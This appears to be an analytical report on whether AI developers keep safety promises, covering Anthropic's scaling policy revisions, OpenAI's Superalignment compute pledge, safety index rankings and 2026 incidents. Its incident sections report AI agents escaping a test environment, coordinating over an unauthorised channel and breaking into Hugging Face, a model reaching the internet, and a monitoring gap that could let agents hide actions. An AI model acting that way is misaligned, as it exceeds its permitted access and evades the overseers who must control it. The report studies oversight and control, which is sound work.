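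The Risk Reports are a bigger change. They cover the models Anthropic sells and any it uses internally that it thinks pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must say in them whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the danger. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

Anthropic must submit a report to outside reviewers only if the report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be free to publish their criticisms. Karnofsky says the threshold is high because suitable reviewers are hard to find and the company has almost no experience working with them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to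 request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers, which makes the process somewhat less dependent on management.

These changes reduce the pressure that Karnofsky described, because staff can now report that a model is dangerous without forcing the company to stop. But a warning is also easier to ignore if the company doesn't have to act on it. Williams and Freund argue that a report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying a launch would cause much less alarm than a pause. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own promises without publishing such reports.

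### Was it ever a commitment?

Many people had understood the 2023 policy to be much firmer. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound them as Ulysses was bound to the mast, and that he should hold the company to it. Some also told him that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't achieve this. He replied that that level of security was unachievable and that the company would change the policy before it had to meet the standard.

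*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces one of the public exchanges that gave this impression. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the promise, and accused the critic of not having read it. After the 2026 revision, Hubinger said he had been describing what the policy required, not predicting that Anthropic would never change it.

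Habryka finds this reply inadequate because he thinks a promise that the company can change whenever it likes isn't a commitment. He imagines a website's operator telling a worried user that its privacy policy forbids it to share private messages. A week later the operator changes the policy, as it had reserved the right to do, and shares them. The original answer was accurate, but the user wanted to know whether the messages would stay private.

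Karnofsky replies that Anthropic couldn't change the policy whenever it liked. He needed a year of difficult work to get the new version through, and he thinks it should have been easier. He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he never regarded a voluntary pause as the purpose of these policies, and METR's original proposal included an exception for developers whose rivals were racing ahead. He argues that if people treat every loosening as dishonourable, companies will avoid ambitious promises and keep bad ones.

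He has a point about the friction. If a commitment is something hard to go back on, a policy that takes a year to change is a commitment to some degree. But the delay came mainly from inside the company, and the leaders who would have had to order a pause were able to remove the promise to pause. Outsiders had no part in the decision and could penalize Anthropic only by trusting it less.

Mowshowitz wants them to impose that penalty. He is glad that Anthropic admitted in advance that it wouldn't keep the promise, and he doesn't argue that it should have paused just to keep its word. Habryka goes further and calls the old policy unworkable. Both still think that a company can be right to break a promise and owe something for having made it. Mowshowitz sees a pattern, because many people had earlier understood from Anthropic's staff that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities,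 and it later did. He now reads the company's commitments as statements of intent, and has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever makes a long and costly pause.

### Which explanation fits?

Cheap talk, one of the four explanations for broken promises, fits ASL-3 badly, because Anthropic described the requirements in detail and did a great deal of work to meet them. It fits the higher levels better, because it is easy to promise to meet a standard that nobody has written. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as largely undefined. Present bias could also explain the missing definition, but a procrastinator would have kept setting new dates for it, and Anthropic didn't.

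Karnofsky says the promise was a mistake, and part of his explanation is convincing. Few people in 2023 knew how hard it would be to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments also seemed much more interested in strict regulation then than they did three years later. But competition was foreseeable, and Anthropic had considered it when it wrote that rivals' dangerous models would not excuse its own. Habryka says he warned Anthropic employees about the security targets. An honest correction should replace the old promise with one that is about as demanding, but the new policy is much less demanding about when to stop.

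Time inconsistency explains more of that gap. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argues that Anthropic used its commitments to recruit people who cared about safety, to dismiss its critics, and to argue for voluntary policies when governments were more willing to regulate. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agrees that the policy played some part in recruitment. He also says that early statements by the company and its staff, including him, made the commitments sound more "ironclad" than they were, which he now considers poor judgement. He disputes the claim about regulation because he thinks the policy was meant to make binding rules more likely.

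A company that only wanted to profit from people's trust might have kept the promise until a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic dropped it earlier and accepted the criticism. But Karnofsky thought that the threshold might be close and that a last-minute change would look much worse, so dropping the promise early was also less damaging to the company.

The most plausible account is that Anthropic chose some of its targets by mistake but dropped the promise to pause because of competition it could have foreseen. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cited competition when he said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

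### What outlasted the promise

Most of what Anthropic had already put into practice survived. The company still tests models for dangerous capabilities, runs the classifiers and employs a Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff can still report violations anonymously, and the board must still approve changes to the policy. Anthropic's report justifying its ASL-3 protections became the model for a regular series of reports. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July keeps the same main sections as version 3.0.

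The company dropped commitments to do things it had never done, such as pausing for a long time or securing its model weights against a determined government. Its governance commitments in version 3.0 also omit the 2023 promises to keep its finances ready for a pause and to test the procedure for one. Path dependence would predict this, since people had built their work around the classifiers but not around a pause.

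The surviving procedures are also the ones that interfere least with the business, so we can't tell from this case whether they lasted because they had become habits or because they were affordable. A better test would be a practised safeguard that suddenly became very expensive, for instance if large customers started leaving for a rival because of the classifiers.

### OpenAI's fifth

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already ran its alignment research. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superhuman AI, chiefly by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over those four years.

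OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which was much less than the fifth of all its computing power that many people remembered. The team's share would shrink as OpenAI bought more. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date and gave the team 20 of them, 5 a year for four years. If the whole company used 25 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, the team's share would fall from 20% to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. OpenAI would have kept its promise by giving the team 20 of the 375 units used over the four years, or about 5%.

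The pledge also had no timetable. OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the team one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last, so nobody could have proved before July 2027 that it had broken the pledge.

In May 2024 Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that from early on managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, and that the team never got close to the promised 20%. Fortune also reported that nobody had settled how to calculate that share. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI published no figures showing how much computing power the team received.

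Sutskever and Leike announced their departures on the same day in mid-May, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. That summer, after American senators asked about the pledge, the company said the pledge had always been meant for safety work across OpenAI, not for one team. In the original announcement, OpenAI said other teams would contribute, which gives this reading some support. But it also introduced the team and the computing power together, as parts of the same effort. The broader reading is also very hard to check, since a company can count a lot of ordinary product work as safety work.

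A mistaken promise is a poor explanation here, because OpenAI didn't announce that the research needed less computing power than expected, and the team was reportedly asking for more. The vague wording suggests cheap talk, while time inconsistency would explain why managers became less willing to provide the computing power after the announcement. OpenAI had used the announcement to invite researchers to apply, and those researchers had already joined by the time they were asking for chips.

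In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other directors to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within days. Sutskever soon regretted his vote, but he lost his board seat and much of his influence. The team might have lasted longer if its most senior supporter hadn't fallen out with Altman. Even so, a safeguard that depends on one person's standing is weak, especially in a crisis, when that person is more likely to lose it.

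The case is also evidence against the idea that developers will give up computing power much more readily than time. Chips were scarce in 2023 and 2024, and a team whose research wasn't delaying any launch reportedly still couldn't get the computing power it had been promised. Buying more chips may eventually end the shortage, but a manager choosing between two projects this week has to refuse one.

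### Where the people and the research went

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May to lead a team working on many of the same problems. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over OpenAI's alignment work after Leike left, then moved to Anthropic in August. Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

The team's research continued after the team itself had ended. Its best-known study, published in December 2023, tested whether a weak supervisor could train a much stronger model, as people would have to do with superhuman AI. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on the labels, including the wrong ones. On language tasks, their best method produced a model that performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but well below what GPT-4 could do with correct labels. Leike continued this line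 of work after moving to Anthropic.

OpenAI continued to do alignment research after the team ended in May 2024, and some of the team's members stayed to do safety research there. In June 2024, the company published its work on identifying the concepts that GPT-4 represents internally. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who co-wrote the December study, also co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 research on catching misbehaviour by monitoring a model's written reasoning.

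This is still the hardest case for the view that early teams persist. The team had a founder in charge, a public pledge of resources and a four-year plan, but it lasted ten months. A defender of the view can say that ten months is too short for path dependence to take hold, and that a group of researchers and their ideas did persist. People who care about the field as a whole can take some comfort that the work continued somewhere. That is much less useful for predicting how OpenAI would behave, because some of the most experienced people had gone to its competitors.

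The contrast with Anthropic's classifiers suggests that early investments are more likely to last when they don't depend on repeated approval. Once engineers had built the classifiers into the product, the protection continued unless someone decided to remove it and explained why. The Superalignment team needed managers to keep approving its requests for scarce chips that other teams could also use, so its work could stop without anyone deciding to break the promise.

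## Do the developers that were more careful early stay more careful later?

Anthropic and OpenAI both backed away from burdensome promises, but a developer can lower its standards and still be more careful than its competitors. Testing whether the ranking lasts requires scoring several developers by the same rules, preferably more than once. A study of 16 companies' promises to the White House comes close to doing this, as does the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has graded leading developers four times since late 2024.

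### Who kept their promises to the White House?

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more did so that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the eight commitments. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

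For example, a company got the point for empowering its trust and safety teams if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got the point.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%.

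The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it reports.) Some of them may have had good security and not disclosed it. The second-lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half the companies scored zero. Nondisclosure is less likely to explain that result, because a company that offers rewards wants people to know about them. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

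The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. The July group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but the researchers suspect that its members' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing early was an indicator of better fit, though an imperfect one, since Inflection signed in July and scored only 36.7%. The other six July signers took the top six places. They are also large or well-funded developers that can afford staff to write and publish safety documents.

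### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The White House study measured companies once, so it can't show whether the leaders stayed ahead, but the index can, at least roughly. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts examined evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. They gave a letter grade for each area they assessed, though not every expert graded all six. The institute converted the grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, zero for an F), averaged them within each area, then averaged the six area scores.

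The table combines these results with the scores the Future of Life Institute published in July and December 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
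| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the first three places each time. Between December and July, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had ranked below xAI in every earlier edition. In the first, Meta got an F and xAI got a D−, according to the United Nations University.

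Meta had published a fuller safety framework and offered rewards for finding flaws that could lead to catastrophic harm. Reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and its governance grade fell from D to F. xAI also did not return the institute's survey, though it had in earlier rounds. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so part of xAI's fall may reflect a lack of cooperation with its graders.

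The average for the eight companies in both recent editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Nearly all of the drop came from the lower five, whose average fell from 1.08 to 0.84, while the average for the top three fell only from 2.35 to 2.32. Over the full year from July 2025, six of the seven companies graded at both the start and the end improved, and only xAI got worse. The indicators changed during that year, so the improvement may not be real, but the grades don't show a general collapse.

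Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified dangers. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, and Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

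The grades for safety frameworks barely reflect these retreats. Between December and July, Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B− and Meta's from D+ to C−. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Some of the retreats may have already affected the December grades, but Anthropic's was too recent, and one reviewer complained that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But a framework has many parts, and a developer can make up for a weaker promise with better reports and more detailed descriptions of the risks. A stable grade is therefore poor evidence that a developer is still as willing to stop.

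### How closely did the order hold?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The calculation below uses the eight companies that appear in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. It omits Mistral, which was new in the July edition and came last, so the other companies' ranks don't change.

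| Company | December rank | July rank | Difference (*d*) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18. With *n* companies, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79.

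Eight companies can be ranked in 40,320 orders, and only about 1.4% of those would match the December order at least this well, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But the three leaders account for almost all of the match. Ranking only the other five companies gives

ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (5 × 24) = 0.1,

which is close to no relationship. This is unsurprising, because in December those five were within 0.19 points of each other, and a slightly harsher reviewer could have reordered them. The result also depends heavily on one company: without xAI, the correlation for the remaining seven is 0.93. A common approximation puts the plausible range for the underlying correlation at roughly 0.2 to 0.96. Even that treats the eight companies as a random sample, which they aren't.

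Seven months is also a short time. For the seven companies graded in both July 2025 and July 2026, the correlation between the two sets of grades is 0.89. The White House scores, which used evidence up to the end of 2024, can be compared with the latest index over a longer period. Only four companies appear in both, if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. OpenAI and Anthropic swapped first and second place, while Google stayed third and Meta fourth. But two rankings of four companies would match at least that closely by chance one time in six, and OpenAI had led Anthropic by only one indicator in the earlier scores.

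A study would need about 30 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5 between early and later carefulness, but far fewer than that train models at the frontier.

### An order that reversed

Openness has been much less stable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. Of the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, rose from 25 to 66 points out of 100.

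The average score across all the companies assessed rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Some of this reflects the method, since the researchers changed many of the indicators in 2025 and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously released, which the new indicators can't explain. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

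A developer could take more precautions while publishing less, so transparency doesn't necessarily reflect care. Still, anyone who used developers' openness in 2023 to predict which would be most open in 2025 would have been badly wrong about Meta and OpenAI.

### What happened to the Seoul commitments?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. By June 2026 only five of the nine companies in the index had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework.

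Keeping the promise to publish a framework separates the top four companies from most of the rest, but it is a weak guide to rank. xAI had a framework and still finished below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had none. Reviewers said no procedure connected xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, so the thresholds committed it to very little. Four of the five companies with frameworks have also loosened them by weakening their pledges to pause.

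### Why the order may look steadier than it is

Part of the index's stability comes from its method. The institute kept all 35 of its December indicators and added two, and much of the evidence is documents that stay online from one edition to the next. The panel also stayed largely the same. Its members know which company they are grading, so a developer's reputation may influence how they read ambiguous evidence. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether reviewers repeated their earlier judgements.

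Both the index and the White House study also rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. The White House study gave a company credit for a relevant step even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The index also uses journalism and other outside evidence, which sometimes shows that a company's conduct differs from its policy. Reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. OpenAI had the best score for risk assessment, yet it told the institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

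A company can also raise its grade fairly easily. The Future of Life Institute wants the index to create reputational pressure and suggests improvements that each company could make with "relatively modest effort". If companies follow that advice, their grades will partly reflect how much they care about scoring well.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises the separate concern that several prominent panel members share strong worries about advanced AI. This could lower every grade without changing the order. Mistral made an objection that does affect the order, telling Axios that the method penalises developers that release their weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Customers can also remove controls, so the objection doesn't settle whether Mistral deserved to finish last, but it shows that the ranking depends on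 a view about who should be responsible for safety.

The main limitation is that neither project measures conduct in a crisis. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Developers were already under competitive pressure, but the reviewers didn't compare how each one behaved when a particular safeguard became burdensome. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that banks' returns in one calm period didn't predict their returns in a crisis. A high correlation between two sets of safety grades doesn't show whether those grades predict AI developers' conduct in a crisis.

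### What would better data look like?

The evidence so far suggests that the gap between the top three developers and the rest has lasted about a year, though all three loosened their promises to pause. It doesn't support fine distinctions among the lower-ranked developers.

Researchers could improve on this without waiting for another crisis. New graders who haven't seen the earlier scores could apply today's indicators to each developer's documents from 2023 and 2024. Researchers could also test the models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the start-up Gray Swan. On a test of whether models cheat to get a high score, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, more than xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious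 instructions hidden in the material they processed. Developers' ranking therefore depends on the test, and a model's good behavior is only indirect evidence of what its developer would sacrifice to maintain it.

Records of decisions would be even more useful. A developer could publish the share of its computing power that went to safety research, how long it tested each model before release, and how often its safety staff asked for a delay and got one. If several developers reported these figures every quarter, outsiders could compare each company's conduct before and after a rival's launch or a serious incident.

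## What did developers do when their models caused incidents in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports METR's findings that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the break-in. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models during safety tests.

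Both companies stopped some of their work, and each later held back a new model. They did this with competitors close behind, which makes the second half of 2026 a better test of crisis conduct than any set of safety grades. Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, which is its main weakness.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices unauthorised activity by an agent, but testing continues |
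| 5–8 July | Security staff repair a service that agents had overloaded, and testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI stops the tests, traces the break-in to its own agents and shuts down a service used for training |
| Late July to August | OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI restricts work on its next flagship model, Astra |
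| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares that Astra has crossed a "Critical" threshold and is safe enough to release |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses again after a research model reaches the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI reportedly drops the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

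### The warnings OpenAI missed

About seven weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the alert on 19 July that led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. The people who handled the security problem on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They fixed the immediate fault and let the tests resume.

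OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents and monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The monitors covered many of its frontier training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident began. OpenAI had also left out some of the safeguards it gives customers, because it wanted to see what its models could do.

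OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI's investigators had used what they learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

Staff kept up a good routine where they were used to running it, but nobody had extended it to the tests, where OpenAI turned out to need it most. The response plan had a different weakness, because it depended on someone recognising that a strange observation was serious. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. A company that had rehearsed a halt would probably have settled those questions earlier.

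### The two-week pause

OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and shut down the service that its models use to run code during training. It restored a more restricted version, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from a score. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

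OpenAI made the pause public on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it needed a broader approach that would extend beyond its Preparedness Framework, and it did not present the pause as something the framework required. The July response therefore followed ordinary security practice more than any promise about AI. A company that finds intruders in its systems will normally shut down the affected parts and restore them in stages.

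OpenAI had made a smaller pause earlier in the year. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a model built for long tasks from its own staff because the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Researchers turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring, and restored limited access several weeks before OpenAI published the account on 20 July. OpenAI withdrew the model before the Hugging Face break-in, so it could not have been reacting to that scandal. But only a limited group inside the company had been using the model, so OpenAI gave up little by withdrawing it.

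### A threshold written in advance

The Preparedness Framework mattered more in August. A model reaches its Critical threshold for hacking ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, might meet this standard. OpenAI moved work on the model into more secure environments, stopped any work that didn't meet the new controls, and told the White House that it would delay the release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* notes that these steps followed the framework's existing rules. According to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this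 may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk.

This is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. OpenAI also acted while the evidence was still ambiguous, as Anthropic did when it activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025.

We can't be sure the written threshold caused the decision. OpenAI had discovered less than three weeks earlier that its agents could break into other companies, and it might have restricted a stronger model anyway. But the threshold gave staff a ready answer about when to act and what to do, which they didn't have in May.

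OpenAI also decided for itself when the restrictions had achieved their purpose. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, OpenAI confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. OpenAI used other filters in addition to these refusals and limited the most advanced hacking functions to selected testers. But OpenAI wanted to sell the model, and it chose both the tests and the standard for passing them.

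### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI says that its new security requirements caused great cost and delay to its research. One of the few figures it gives is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights). This is far less than 20% of all OpenAI's computing power, because the company doesn't monitor everything. But monitoring uses computing power for as long as it continues, so outsiders would need regular figures to know whether OpenAI was keeping it up.

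The August restrictions on Astra seem to have reduced OpenAI's overall use of computing power surprisingly little. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, the company cut the chips it gave to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning by 59.2%. It gave 17.2% more to other models, and this increase offset about 85% of the cut.

Those percentages imply that OpenAI's total use of computing for this work fell by between 2% and 3%. If it was using 100 units beforehand, about 25 went to Astra-class models and about 75 to the rest. A week later, Astra-class models were using about 10 units and the others about 87. Researchers had shifted most of the computing freed from Astra-class models to other models.

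A developer can therefore keep a promise to pause one model without slowing down much overall. The substitute work was presumably less valuable, or researchers would have been doing it already, but some of it may have advanced the next generation of models. OpenAI argues that debates about the pace of AI should consider where computing power goes when a developer restricts part of its work.

The July shutdown was more disruptive. OpenAI reports that it sharply reduced the computing power it used for reinforcement learning, though it gives no percentage. Until 6 August, much of what it still ran on Astra-class models tested the new safeguards.

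The delay fell mostly on products that customers were not yet expecting. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would still release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in *急踩刹车* ("Slamming on the brakes") for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the three months to June, or about $0.5 billion a week. The company kept selling its existing models throughout the pause, so it probably lost very little revenue at the time.

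OpenAI was under pressure, though. Its revenue had grown 18% from the previous quarter, but some investors were disappointed because Anthropic was doing much better. Its operating loss had also widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. This gave OpenAI a good reason to keep its next models on schedule. Some online commenters quoted by Liu were more skeptical, arguing that a developer could use safety to explain a training run that was going badly and nobody outside could tell the difference.

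### The September pause

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Press reports disagree about the date. OpenAI, quoted in The Tribune, said it restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began on 20 September.

This time OpenAI's monitoring caught the problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian report on the company's new shutdown system. After July, OpenAI had extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It had also introduced a rule that if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from May, when an observer had to persuade other people that something was wrong.

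In the September pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed these flaws and barred its models from the internet before it resumed training. Across both pauses, it stopped important training for 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October.

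By November OpenAI had built the Control Room, a central system that can stop a model's work anywhere in its research infrastructure within 35 seconds. Every task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved argument that the task is safe. If the Control Room fails, frontier models stop running until it works again. Path dependence should protect this kind of safeguard, because engineers now have to go through it to do their ordinary work. The Control Room also makes the next pause technically easier, although someone still has to decide to pause.

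### The model OpenAI held back

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI abandoned the release of Astra's successor around the end of September after the model did worse on safety tests, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). According to the same article, OpenAI confirmed part of this in a document published on 18 November, saying it had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria.

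Holding back the model is stronger evidence than the two-week pause, because the model was close to release and the delay directly postponed revenue. Here too, OpenAI already had a procedure, since testing models before release was one of its most practised routines.

OpenAI's sacrifice was still limited, because customers could keep using Astra and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. Businesses don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, so a model that fails this kind of safety test may be a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Commercial caution and concern for public safety would both have led OpenAI to wait.

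### What outside reviewers could confirm

Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, and the devices they used never left the building.

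METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. It also estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent activity by OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, which left up to a quarter outside the system, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The estimate describes the monitoring as it stood by 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during METR's visit.

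OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this when they published their findings on 22 October. Outsiders therefore have independent confirmation that the monitoring was incomplete, but only OpenAI's word that these fixes, and the ones made before the restart on 1 October, worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so July's break-in was far from the only case.

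The terms of the review also limited what the public could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The reviewers expect future reviews to be more open. A three-week visit is also too short to show whether a company keeps its new controls after attention fades.

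### What Anthropic stopped

In mid-August, Anthropic told reporters that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, however, it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into other organisations during evaluations of this kind, so halting them addressed the problem directly. Anthropic stopped this work even though it had removed the general promise to pause from its safety framework six months earlier.

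Anthropic made a larger decision in the autumn, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had raised its standards for alignment and security and did not yet meet them. He stressed that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

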